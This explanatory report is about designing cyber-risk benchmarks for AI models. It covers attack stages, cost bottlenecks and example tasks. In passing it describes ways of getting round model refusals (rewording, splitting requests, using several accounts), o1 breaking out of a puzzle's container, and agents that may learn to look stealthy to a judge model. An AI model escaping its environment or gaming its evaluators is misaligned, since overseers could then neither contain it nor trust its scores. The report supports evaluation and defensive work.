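# Benchmarks for Cyber-Risk from AI Systems: Designing Test Tasks That Match Real Attacks

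## What a cyber-risk benchmark measures and how attacks are divided into stages

A cyber-risk benchmark scores an AI system on a set of tasks drawn from the work of computer intruders. AI developers and government institutes run these benchmarks on new models to help decide how to handle each model before the public can use it. The developer may release the model as it is, or first add safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests or running a second program that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It may limit access to vetted users, or warn network defenders that attackers will soon have a better tool. If the benchmark's tasks don't resemble real attacks, the score can lead to the wrong decision.

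Most large developers have set thresholds in advance for when a model's cyber capabilities would lead to closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, collects these thresholds. They reflect two recurring concerns, that a model will give people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks and that it will run an attack from start to finish with no human involved. Amazon asks whether a model would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta's threshold is the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. OpenAI's "High" level, which is below "Critical", covers automated operations against reasonably hardened targets.

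The Forum doesn't define any of the thresholds on its list as a test score, so someone has to argue whether a given score means a threshold has been reached. The Forum concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence settles the question, or how much help counts as "significant".

### The seven stages in one breach

An intrusion takes many steps that call for different skills. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, sorted these steps into seven stages for the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. They took the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it covers the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. They argued that an attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. They meant this as advice for defenders, but it is also useful for designing tests,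 because a human attacker still has to do any stage that a model cannot.

In late 2013, thieves stole data on some 40 million card accounts and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) traces the attack through the stages. The committee's staff relied on press reports and outside experts, and several steps remain unconfirmed.

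*Reconnaissance* is research on possible targets. The attackers may have needed little more than a search engine, which at the time turned up Target's supplier portal and files with clues to its internal network. *Weaponization* combines a malicious program with something that will set it off, here probably a PDF or an Office document. *Delivery* brings the package to the victim, in this case through emails to Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. *Exploitation* is the moment the intruder's code runs, because of a software flaw or because a user opened the wrong file. *Installation* gives the intruder a lasting foothold. The malware on Fazio's machines seems to have recorded the password that let the attackers into Target.

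The attackers entered Target's own network on November 12, and much of the sequence then began again inside it. In the second half of November they put card-stealing malware on a small number of tills, and by November 30 they had it on most of them. *Command and control* is the channel through which intruders direct the compromised machines from outside. The committee established that the attackers kept this channel open, but not how. In the last stage, *actions on objectives*, attackers carry out what they broke in to do. From December 2 their software sent about 11 gigabytes of card data to outside servers over two weeks, only during business hours, presumably to hide in the traffic. Target's security software had raised alerts each time the attackers installed the program that sent the data out, but nobody acted on them. The company learned of the breach from the Department of Justice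 on December 12.

Some stages required more of the attackers than others. The malware on the tills was a tailored version of a product that criminal forums sold for $1,800 to $2,300. A director at the security firm McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while a Homeland Security official called it "incredibly sophisticated". The committee could not explain how the attackers got from a billing portal to the tills. A benchmark that had a model write the malware would have tested its ability to make something that anyone could buy for about $2,000.

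The borders between stages also vary by source. Hutchins and his co-authors put lateral movement, the passage from one machine to the next inside a network, under actions on objectives, while the committee discusses it under installation. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) puts a closely related step, gaining higher permissions on a machine, under command and control. It also counts writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) as weaponization, though a casual reader would look for it under exploitation. Two benchmarks could therefore test the same skill and report it under different stages, so a designer who reports results by stage also has to publish which stage each task is assigned to.

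### What ATT&CK adds

Seven stages are too coarse for writing tasks, because a designer cannot tell from a label like "Installation" what the model should have to do. ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013, is more detailed. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains its levels. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, such as getting hold of passwords. A technique is the way of doing it, such as copying stored credentials off a compromised computer, and a sub-technique narrows this to one place or method. A procedure is a particular implementation seen in a real intrusion. Tactics come in no fixed order, and an attack may skip some of them, so ATT&CK suits a case like Target's better than a fixed sequence of seven stages does.

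The October 2026 edition of MITRE's catalogue lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud systems (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Older studies count 14 tactics because MITRE did not split "defense evasion" in two until April 2026 (MITRE, April *Updates*, 2026). The entries come mainly from public incident reports and threat intelligence, so the catalogue best covers what defenders have noticed and published.

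That leaves a gap where AI is concerned. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and matched all 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK. But the edition they used had no entry for an AI system that runs the attack chain by itself and decides each next step as it goes, which distinguished their most dangerous case. MITRE has since added AI-enabled techniques.

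### The test formats

The cheapest format is the knowledge test, a set of multiple-choice or open questions about security. Evaluators can run thousands of these questions automatically and compare models on equal terms. The results show what a model can state, but a model that explains lateral movement correctly may still fail to carry it out on an actual network.

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model solves a self-contained puzzle, often one written for human security competitions, by recovering a hidden string of characters. The string makes grading easy, which helps explain the format's popularity. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta have all cited the same collection, Cybench. A real intruder, however, has no such clear instruction and cannot be sure that a solution exists. Many of the puzzles also have published solutions, which may be in the model's training data.

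A third format uses real software with known flaws. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the field, describes ExploitGym, in which the model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to extend it into a working exploit. The 898 instances cover ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine V8 and the Linux kernel. These tasks are much closer than puzzles to what an attacker works with, but the model does not have to find the flaw, get into a network or stay there.

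A cyber range is a network of simulated machines on which the model can attempt several stages in a row: finding its way around, gaining permissions, moving to other machines and reaching a goal. As in a CTF task, the designers normally plant a path, so the evaluators know that a route exists. The Forum points out that ranges may have no defenders. This would have made little difference at Target, where staff did not respond to the alerts, but an attentive security team at another company could stop an attack that would succeed on such a range.

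Open-target tasks have no planted path. The model works on a real system, with its owner's permission, and nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find. Success is strong evidence of the model's ability because there was no existing answer to look up, but failure is hard to interpret because the system may have had no flaw within reach. The closest example in Guo and colleagues' survey is a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which AI-driven systems found and patched real zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

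Human uplift studies are the only format that directly observes whether an AI model helps people carry out security tasks. Researchers assign participants, ideally at random, to work either with the model or with ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how the two groups perform on the same tasks. The results apply to the kind of participant recruited, so a finding about students may not carry over to an experienced criminal group.

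### The conditions behind a score

A language model only produces text, so to attack anything it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output, keeps notes and lets it try again. In cyber tests the scaffold usually includes a command line and standard hacking tools. The Forum warns that developers build scaffolds differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Scores also depend on the token budget, which caps how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the model may use in one attempt. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a promising approach scores zero, the same as a model that made no progress. An attacker who can pay for more tokens, or who has a better scaffold, may get further than the evaluator did.

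Evaluators also switch the safeguards off for part of the testing, because a model that refuses a task fails it, and the evaluator then learns about the model's refusal training but nothing about its underlying skill. Attackers get around safeguards by rewording a request until the model complies, splitting it into harmless-looking parts, or spreading it over several accounts. A test without safeguards therefore estimates the risk if they fail. According to the Forum, developers often test again with the safeguards in place, and once more close to release, because late rounds of training can change what a model can do.

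### Capability, uplift, marginal risk and harm

According to Siddik, the best ExploitGym results as of July 2026 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits for 157 of the 898 instances (about 17%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which produced them for 120. The count of 157 measures *capability*, what the model can do under test conditions, if we assume that the model worked out the exploits itself. But the flaws are known, and if the training data included published exploits for some of them, the model produced part of that count from memory.

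*Uplift* is the improvement in an attacker's results with the model over the same attacker's results without it. An expert who could have written all 157 exploits saves some time. A beginner who doesn't know how to use an exploit may gain nothing, and people in between could well gain the most. *Marginal risk* is the increase in risk over what attackers could already do with everything available to them, including search engines, hacking tools, exploits for sale and older models. If a free tool would have done the same job, uplift over an attacker with no tools can be large while marginal risk is close to zero. *Harm* is the damage itself, such as stolen money, leaked data or hospitals that cannot open their records. It occurs only if somebody wants to attack, the target still runs the flawed software, and the rest of the attack chain succeeds.

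The same result of 157 is consistent with very different situations. If the exploits are original, a mid-level criminal gang could not have written or bought anything similar, and the gang uses them on companies that have not updated their software, then all four are present. If the companies have updated, the capability and the uplift remain, but the harm does not follow. If the model merely reproduced exploits that anyone can download, the result shows little of any of the four. Siddik states that such benchmarks give "cyber-capable" a working meaning and do not estimate real-world risk.

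### What "fine-grained" means

Here, a benchmark is fine-grained if it reports results by stage and by difficulty instead of as one total. Guo and colleagues are among those who call for such benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has five easy and five hard tasks for each stage, 70 in all, and two models each solve 28. Their totals would be the same even if they solved tasks at different stages or of different difficulty.

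| Stage | Model A, easy | Model A, hard | Model B, easy | Model B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Weaponization | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Delivery | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Installation | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Command and control | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Actions on objectives | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (invented numbers) | 28 | 0 | 18 | 10 |

Model A can do the routine work at every stage of an attack but none of the difficult work. It might carry a beginner through an attack on a poorly defended small business. Model B would not get that beginner past the delivery stage. But it can do the difficult part for an experienced group that already knows how to get into networks and stay there, which lets the group aim at far better defended targets. A developer worried about A would look at what ordinary users can ask for. For B, it makes more sense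 to warn software makers early and limit the release to vetted users. The total score of 28 does not show which response is appropriate.

Real misuse gives this some support. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69% used AI to develop malware and other tools, and only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. The number of different techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27), so which steps the AI helped with mattered more than how many. I would not rely too heavily on these figures, because they cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and because its risk score gives extra weight to steps like lateral movement, which explains part of the pattern.

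A benchmark that reports results by stage and difficulty needs many more tasks than one that reports a single total. With five tasks in a cell, one lucky solution changes the result by 20 percentage points, so the difference between 4 and 3 in the reconnaissance row is not meaningful.

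## Choosing the attacks to model and finding their costly stages

Nobody can write enough tasks to cover every kind of attack at every stage and difficulty, so a designer has to pick a few representative attacks and decide which of their stages need the most tasks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed published attempt at both. It argues that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is a collapse in the cost of attacks. For example, finding a zero-day vulnerability can take an expert months, and that expense has limited some attacks to well-funded groups. If a model does much of the work, more groups can afford to try.

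Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking these costs with a method borrowed from inflation statistics. A statistics office can't track every price, so it chooses a basket of typical goods and checks their prices at intervals. Evaluators would similarly choose a basket of typical attacks and estimate the costs of their stages again as models improve. The rest of the plan, including the 50 tasks on which the researchers tested a Gemini model, depends on which attacks are chosen.

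### Filling the basket

They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. They added breach investigations by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, and a list of major incidents kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They then used three criteria to select seven types of attack. *Prevalence* is how often a type of attack occurs. *Severity* is the damage it can do, in money, disruption, reputation or leaked data. *Likelihood to benefit from AI* is whether a model could let more people carry out the attack, or let the same people carry it out faster and more often.

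| Attack type | What the attacker does | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files | Democratic National Committee email leak, 2016 |
| Malware | Runs harmful software on the victim's machines | WannaCry, 2017 |
| Denial of service | Floods a system with traffic until it stops responding | Dyn, 2016 |
| Man in the middle | Secretly reads or alters traffic between two parties | Superfish, 2015 |
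| SQL injection | Slips database commands into a website's input fields | TalkTalk, 2015 |
| Zero-day attack | Uses a flaw that the software's makers don't know about | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants a script in a web page that other people open | Roundcube webmail, 2024 |

The most common attacks are often not the most severe. Phishing happens every day, but most of it does little damage, while Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a single event. Rodriguez and colleagues do not publish a rule for combining the criteria, so another team with the same data could reasonably have chosen a different set of seven attacks.

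The third criterion requires designers to judge in advance where AI will help, which is what the benchmark is supposed to determine. If they wrongly decide that AI would be of little help in some type of attack, they will leave that type out of the basket, and the benchmark's results won't reveal the mistake.

The seven types also overlap. Phishing is a way in, malware is a tool, and "zero-day" describes how much the defender knows about a flaw, so one attack can involve all three. Stuxnet was malware that used zero-day flaws, and the paper files a ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot under phishing. This overlap matters for a benchmark mostly because a designer who gives each type equal weight may test the same skill several times without noticing. Listing complete attack chains instead, such as "phishing email to a supplier, then theft of card data", would avoid this but make the list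 much longer.

### What observed misuse leaves out

A record of misuse contains only what someone could observe. Many of the examples that Rodriguez and colleagues give for each stage match, almost word for word, those in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025). That report covers how government-backed groups that Google was already tracking used the Gemini web application. Google did the research during 2024, according to TechTarget. Such a record largely omits ordinary criminals, groups that Google had not identified, and anyone who used another company's model or ran one on their own computers.

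Gemini's safeguards also affected the record. The model helped with common tasks such as explaining concepts and simple coding, but refused more elaborate or openly malicious requests. An attacker who needed serious help would have learned to look elsewhere, so the record leans towards help that looks harmless. It can't show how much a model with weaker safeguards would have contributed. A logged request also doesn't prove that an attack followed.

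Later events have exposed some of the gaps. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. Google did not think they had used Gemini, so a basket built only from Gemini logs would have missed this case. The report also describes supply-chain attacks, in which intruders tamper with software that their targets later install. None of the seven types covers these, although SolarWinds, one of the most damaging intrusions of the past decade, was a supply-chain attack.

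Records of misuse also go out of date quickly. In January 2025, Google saw groups using AI to work more productively, but not to develop new capabilities. By that November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had reported AI-enabled malware in active operations. A year later, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, it announced the first attackers it had seen automate both finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved.

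The alternative is to work backwards from the damage. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who start with the worst outcomes they can imagine, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. They study precedents like NotPetya, the 2017 malware that wiped computers around the world, and hold workshops with security specialists. They then write scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaw, the stages and the likely impact. These scenarios can include attacks that no one has tried yet, but they depend heavily on the participants' imagination and don't show how often such attacks happen. Designers probably need both methods, and should publish which attacks were observed and which came from a workshop.

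### The survey of thirteen attacks

After choosing a basket of attacks, the designer has to find the bottlenecks in each. Rodriguez and colleagues first drew up lists of bottlenecks from Mandiant's data. The malware list includes most of the attack chain: writing the malware, hiding it from security software, getting it onto the target, keeping it there and communicating with it. The lists cover all seven attack types except cross-site scripting. They don't give a cost for any item, so a designer can't use them to rank the bottlenecks.

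The team then ran a survey to get numbers. They picked thirteen attacks that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. They excluded attacks from before 2010 to keep to modern defences. Two hit critical infrastructure (Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid). Three were destructive or held data to ransom (WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service). Four were espionage: SolarWinds, Duqu 2.0, the 2023 Storm-0558 intrusion at Microsoft, and the theft of personnel files from the US government's Office of Personnel Management. The remaining four were large data breaches at Target, Anthem, Equifax and Marriott.

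Ten offensive security experts, all from Google, estimated what a Google security expert of median skill, working without AI, would need to repeat these attacks. Each reviewed two attacks, using a detailed description of what the attackers did and achieved at every stage. They gave ranges for days of work and for direct expenses such as hardware, and rated their confidence. They also estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker might need, so that the original attackers' mistakes would not inflate the figures. Seven attacks had two reviewers, who read each other's reasoning and could revise their numbers. The other six had one reviewer, and a second expert commented anonymously on the estimates.

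Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days of work to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and calculated each stage's share of the total. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources. The last column below is calculated from their shares.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost | Cut in total cost if this stage becomes ten times cheaper |
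|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 | 32.3% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 | 17.3% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 | 15.8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 | 8.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 | 7.5% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 | 5.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 | 2.9% |

Each share is an average over all thirteen attacks, not only those in which the stage was a bottleneck. A bottleneck takes at least 10% by definition, and four of the averages are below that. The seven shares also add up to about 100, as averages over all thirteen attacks should. It is less clear whether the dollar figures cover all thirteen.

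The thirteen attacks had 34 bottlenecks in total, typically two or three each. The bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages in the large data breaches than in the other attacks, so a benchmark for data theft has less reason to concentrate on weaponization.

### How far to trust the shares

SolarWinds distorts the table. Without it, the average share of actions on objectives falls from 17.60% to 11.00%, and its average cost from $525,000 to $16,500. If both percentages are averages over every attack included, this last stage must have taken about 97% of the resources in SolarWinds (13 × 17.60 − 12 × 11.00 = 96.8). Rodriguez and colleagues call the attack an outlier but don't discuss it further. Removing it raises weaponization to about 39% and leaves actions on objectives nearly level with exploitation, at around 11% each. Weaponization and reconnaissance remain the top two stages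 either way, but the order of the stages below them is too sensitive to this one attack to be reliable.

With only thirteen attacks, each one makes up almost 8% of every average, and the figures for six of them started with a single person's estimate. The selection also leaves some types of attack without a cost estimate. For instance, none of the thirteen is mainly a denial-of-service attack, although that type is in the basket.

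All ten experts work for Google, which matters more than the salary does. If labour is the only cost, the salary doesn't affect the shares, because doubling it doubles the cost of every stage. If direct expenses are included, a lower salary would raise the share of stages that need a lot of equipment. Skill also affects the shares. A Google security engineer may install a lasting foothold in a few days, which would explain why installation's share is only 3.20%, while a novice might never manage it. Many of the developers' thresholds concern such novices, so a small share in this table is a poor reason to drop a stage from a benchmark meant to detect help for them.

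Another problem is that the experts estimated the cost of making each component, but criminals can often buy components instead. The basis of the Target malware sold for about $2,000, roughly one day's pay for an expert earning $500,000 a year. For a gang with access to such markets, weaponization could be a far smaller share of the total cost than the survey implies.

Finally, every attack on the list had progressed far, and the experts knew how it was done. Someone repeating a known attack avoids the dead ends, the well-defended targets and the attempts that defenders stopped. The estimates therefore probably understate the cost of reconnaissance, and perhaps also of movement inside a network. More cases and other experts would help with most of these problems. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, lists bottleneck analysis and the mapping of historical operations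 among the foundational work that the field still has to do.

### What a cheaper stage saves

Suppose the shares are roughly right and the average attack costs 100 units, 35.94 of them for weaponization. If a model makes weaponization ten times cheaper, that stage costs 3.59 units. The other stages cost the same as before, so the total falls to about 68 units, a saving of about 32%. In general, if a stage takes a share *s* of the cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, the total falls by a fraction *s* × (1 − 1/*k*). Even free weaponization would save only about 36%. The same limit appears in computing as Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a program can't save more time than that part used.

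With a fixed budget, an attacker could now pay for about 48% more attacks. That is a serious increase, but far less than the tenfold improvement that a score on weaponization tasks might suggest. If reconnaissance also became ten times cheaper, the total saving would be about half of the attack's original cost. To make the whole attack ten times cheaper, an attacker would need tenfold savings at every stage.

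The 32% is an average of thirteen percentages, and individual attacks can differ greatly from it. In a hypothetical example, an attack that spends 80% of its resources on weaponization becomes 72% cheaper, and one that spends 10% becomes 9% cheaper. If the survey's dollar figures cover all thirteen attacks, weaponization made up only a quarter of their total cost, because SolarWinds was so expensive, and the saving weighted by dollar cost is 22%.

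The calculation also assumes that attackers pay for every stage again in each attack, which often isn't true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an exploit costs $100,000 to develop and each victim then costs another $2,000 in work. The exploit makes up 98% of the total cost for one victim but 9% for 500 victims, in which case a tenfold saving on the exploit lowers the total by about 8%. A model that writes exploits would therefore make it easier for new groups to start such attacks, but wouldn't do much for a group that already attacks at scale. The survey priced one repetition of each attack, so its results can't separate these two effects. A benchmark designer could separate them by asking experts which costs recur with each victim.

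The cost of using AI reduces any saving it brings attackers. Google's analysts regard the cost of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

### Steps that limit the number of attacks

Making attacks cheaper does not necessarily make them much more common. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* starts from the current number of attacks. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000. It may be a rate-limiting step, which gets steeply harder the more an attacker does it, as when a gang runs out of companies with a certain weakness. Or it may be a counter-reaction, such as police attention or better defences, that grows with the number of attacks.

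A rate-limiting step differs from a bottleneck in DeepMind's sense because even a cheap step can hold up the whole attack if its raw material is scarce. If an attacker can repeat an expensive step indefinitely, the only limit is the budget. The Institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase attacks if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps and doesn't help defenders to the same degree, and if no important counter-reaction is at work.

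Its analysis of phishing shows how hard the first condition can be to meet. In a targeted campaign that aims to get from one employee's computer into the rest of the company, the Institute counts five bottlenecks: finding suitable people, writing to them convincingly, moving between machines, gaining higher permissions, and identifying data worth stealing. A model that writes excellent emails removes one of the five. If the aim is only to talk the victim into a money transfer, the attacker doesn't need the steps inside the network. The Institute expects AI agents to increase such scams, at least where the attacker has a large supply of possible victims.

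How much AI helps with denial of service depends on the kind of traffic. A crude flood requires many hijacked machines and a profitable, unprotected target. AI won't do much to create either, so the Institute expects only marginal growth in these attacks. A subtler attack imitates real visitors and needs a script written for each website. Having to write those scripts by hand limited the number of victims, but a model can write them. A benchmark with one set of denial-of-service tasks would fail to distinguish the two kinds of attack.

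The Institute calls DeepMind's analysis far more comprehensive than its own, but criticises it for ignoring how defenders respond and for leaving out softer skills such as money laundering. The second criticism directly affects the table of shares, because the seven stages stop at the theft. The thieves who stole card numbers from Target still had to turn them into cash. If laundering money or finding buyers is the hardest part of a criminal operation, no benchmark built on the seven stages will show it.

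The argument rests on judgement, with no measurements of which steps limit the rate of attacks. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *AI and Cybersecurity* describes itself as an early and partial draft, written with a panel of security experts. It includes analyses of phishing and denial of service, but the planned analyses of websites, critical infrastructure and supply chains have not been published.

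### When one cheap stage is enough

The Institute writes "if", but its reasoning suggests "only if", meaning that attacks can't rise much as long as one rate-limiting step remains. This stronger claim matters more to benchmark designers because it would mean that a high score at a single stage is rarely alarming. It holds only in some situations.

The simplest exception is an attack with one rate-limiting step, where help with that step alone satisfies the first condition. An experienced group that lacks only exploits faces such an attack. An average cost share means little for this group, because it could not get the missing stage at any price it could pay. Criminals who can buy everything else they need on the market are in the same position.

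When profits are low, a saving at one stage can also be enough to make an attack worthwhile. If an attack costs $10,000 and brings in $8,000 on average from a small company, attackers have no reason to attempt it. A 32% saving cuts the cost to about $6,800, and every company of that kind becomes worth attacking. (These numbers are invented.) *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related argument about organisations that have spent little on security because they assumed attackers had no reason to bother with them. The increase in attacks would depend on how many potential victims are just short of being profitable to attack, which neither the survey nor the Institute's draft estimates.

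Chances of success combine differently from costs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of getting through each stage to find the chance of completing the attack. In another invented example, six stages succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, so the whole attack works about 5% of the time. Raising the weak stage to 80% would raise the overall rate to about 43%. A designer therefore also has reason to give more tasks to a stage where attackers fail most often, even if they spend little on it. These estimates are very rough, however. For one kind of attack, the same paper gets 8.4% by multiplying stages and 60% by another method, and treats the gap as an open question.

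A counter-reaction may come too late to prevent a surge in attacks. In Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, a panelist says that when an easy exploit appears, ransomware groups all use it at once, scan the internet for vulnerable organisations, and run out of victims within a couple of weeks. A lull follows until the next exploit. Making one stage of the attack easy is therefore enough to cause two weeks of real damage, and if AI shortened the wait between exploits, the surges could merge. Another panelist says that some state-backed groups are limited by their intelligence about the target and rarely by technical skill, so easier exploits would change little for them.

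CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from a think tank at Georgetown University, reviews the arguments on both sides and finds no general answer to whether defenders gain as much as attackers. A tool that finds flaws helps defenders most before the software is released. After release, they have to test each fix before installing it, and attackers can target whoever is slowest. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that in late 2026 Google found attackers whose AI systems compared software before and after a security update, worked out what the update had repaired, and built an exploit for that flaw. A company that installs such an update late is worse off than before its release.

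The zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026 involves several of these conditions. It let an intruder get past the second login check of a popular administration tool, but only with a valid username and password. AI had made the exploit easier to develop, but attackers still had to obtain credentials. That was not much of an obstacle, since stolen credentials are plentiful. Google found more than 23,800 harvested passwords, keys and other secrets on a single criminal server, according to Help Net Security. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, but Google told the software's makers first and believes it may have prevented the campaign. On the Institute's argument, the first condition looks close to met, and a counter-reaction decided the outcome.

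When AI removes one bottleneck, the bottlenecks also shift to other stages. After the tenfold saving on weaponization, that stage takes about 5% of the average attack's remaining cost, which is below DeepMind's 10% line. Reconnaissance rises to about 28% and actions on objectives to about 26%. A benchmark with most of its tasks on weaponization would then concentrate on a stage attackers no longer struggle with, so the other stages need tasks from the start.

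## Building test tasks for each stage

To turn an attack stage into a test task, a designer must decide which capability to measure, what format to use, what the model gets at the start, and what counts as success. Ideally, a program can check for success, because evaluators run the same tasks many times on many models.

### A reconnaissance task

An invented task modelled on the Target breach, where a search engine could turn up the supplier portal, would test whether an AI system can work out from public material which outside firm can log in to a retailer's network.

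The easiest reconnaissance task to build would be a question about how attackers research a company's suppliers, graded by a second model. Most of the reconnaissance benchmarks that Guo and colleagues surveyed use this format. To test whether a model can do this research and not only describe it, the designer has to build something for the model to search, such as a fictional retailer with 300 web pages of press releases, job advertisements and supplier documents, most of them irrelevant.

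The model gets the retailer's name, a tool for opening pages and a token budget. It has to list the suppliers itself as part of the task. To succeed, it has to name the right supplier and the page that proves the supplier has access, and a program compares both with a stored answer. With 20 suppliers, a model that guesses the name is right 5% of the time. If it also has to guess the page, its chance falls to 1 in 6,000.

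Several parts of real reconnaissance are missing. The designer has already chosen the victim, whereas a criminal may have thousands of companies to choose from. The task is certain to have an answer, and a wrong lead only uses up tokens. The 300 pages are also tidier than the internet. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews research on gathering information from public sources. It covers a group of studies in which language models helped collect such material, none of which tested non-English sources, the dark web, encrypted platforms or manipulated content. Adding a second language and some misleading pages would take a designer little effort.

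The task also involves no contact with the target's machines. Such contact requires a different skill, so it needs a separate task. AutoPenBench, a set of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), includes some of this work. Guo and colleagues report that simple AI agents could find possible victims on a network but could not identify the vulnerable services running on them, partly because standard scanning tools return little information.

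### An evasion task

Evasion means avoiding detection by defenders. An attacker may need it at any of the seven stages, though it isn't a stage itself, so a designer has to test it as part of a particular job. In another invented task, the model starts with an ordinary employee's access to one computer in a small simulated network and has to copy a certain file to a second computer without setting off the detection software. A self-contained puzzle wouldn't work here because it contains nothing that could detect the model.

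The model gets a login, a file name and a warning that security software is running. Naming the software would make the task easier than a real attack, where attackers often have to identify it themselves.

A model passes if the file arrives and the software logs no alert above a chosen level. The file must arrive because a model that does nothing causes no alerts either. The designer should also have someone copy the file carelessly and confirm that alerts appear. If none appear, every model that copies the file will pass.

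This task mostly leaves out people. The Target theft would count as a failure by this standard because it set off alerts, even though nobody acted on them. At another company, an analyst might notice weeks later what the software had missed. A pass also applies only to one product with one set of detection rules.

*StealthBench* (2026) requires fewer resources because it uses language models to read records of attacks attempted by AI agents and judge how stealthy the agents were. The benchmark measures how well the models judge stealth. They look for mistakes that would give an attacker away, such as leaked passwords or actions likely to set off a series of alerts. It is not yet known whether real detection software would catch the same mistakes, so for now a good stealth score mainly means that another model rated the attack as discreet. An agent might also learn to look stealthy to the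 judge while making the same mistakes. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) combines a judge model's assessment with counts a program can make, such as the number of times the agent retried a step, which makes the judge's errors easier to notice.

### What a program can check

The simplest check is whether the model returns the hidden string in a CTF task, but this doesn't show how the model got it. Guo and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o1 once broke into the software container around a puzzle instead of solving it as intended. They also note that several tasks in InterCode-CTF, another collection, were broken or unsolvable, which makes models look weaker than they are.

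*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines the full records of what six models did on 240 puzzles from four collections, including Cybench. That makes at least 1,440 attempts, which two language models judge.

Installation has no natural equivalent of the hidden string, because the attacker's aim is to keep access over time. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this stage with 203 tasks, each of which has four parts: the access the model starts with, the state of the machine, the goal, and a series of checks. The model sees everything except the checks. It starts on a machine that an attacker has already broken into, so a model that is bad at exploitation can still be tested on installation. Afterwards, the evaluators cancel the original login, restart services or reboot the machine, depending on the task, and look for fresh evidence that the foothold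 still works. The researchers wrote and tested a reference solution for every task, which shows that all of them are solvable.

A model gets credit for a level only if it has passed all the earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had three attempts at each task. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| What the program checks | Tasks passed, out of 203 |
|---|---|
| The files the model wrote are valid | 152 |
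| The operating system has accepted them | 114 |
| The foothold works under normal conditions | 98 |
| It works after the original login is gone | 94 |
| It recovers when services restart | 93 |
| It comes back after a reboot or similar reset | 91 |
| All of this, with the machine's legitimate functions intact | 86 |

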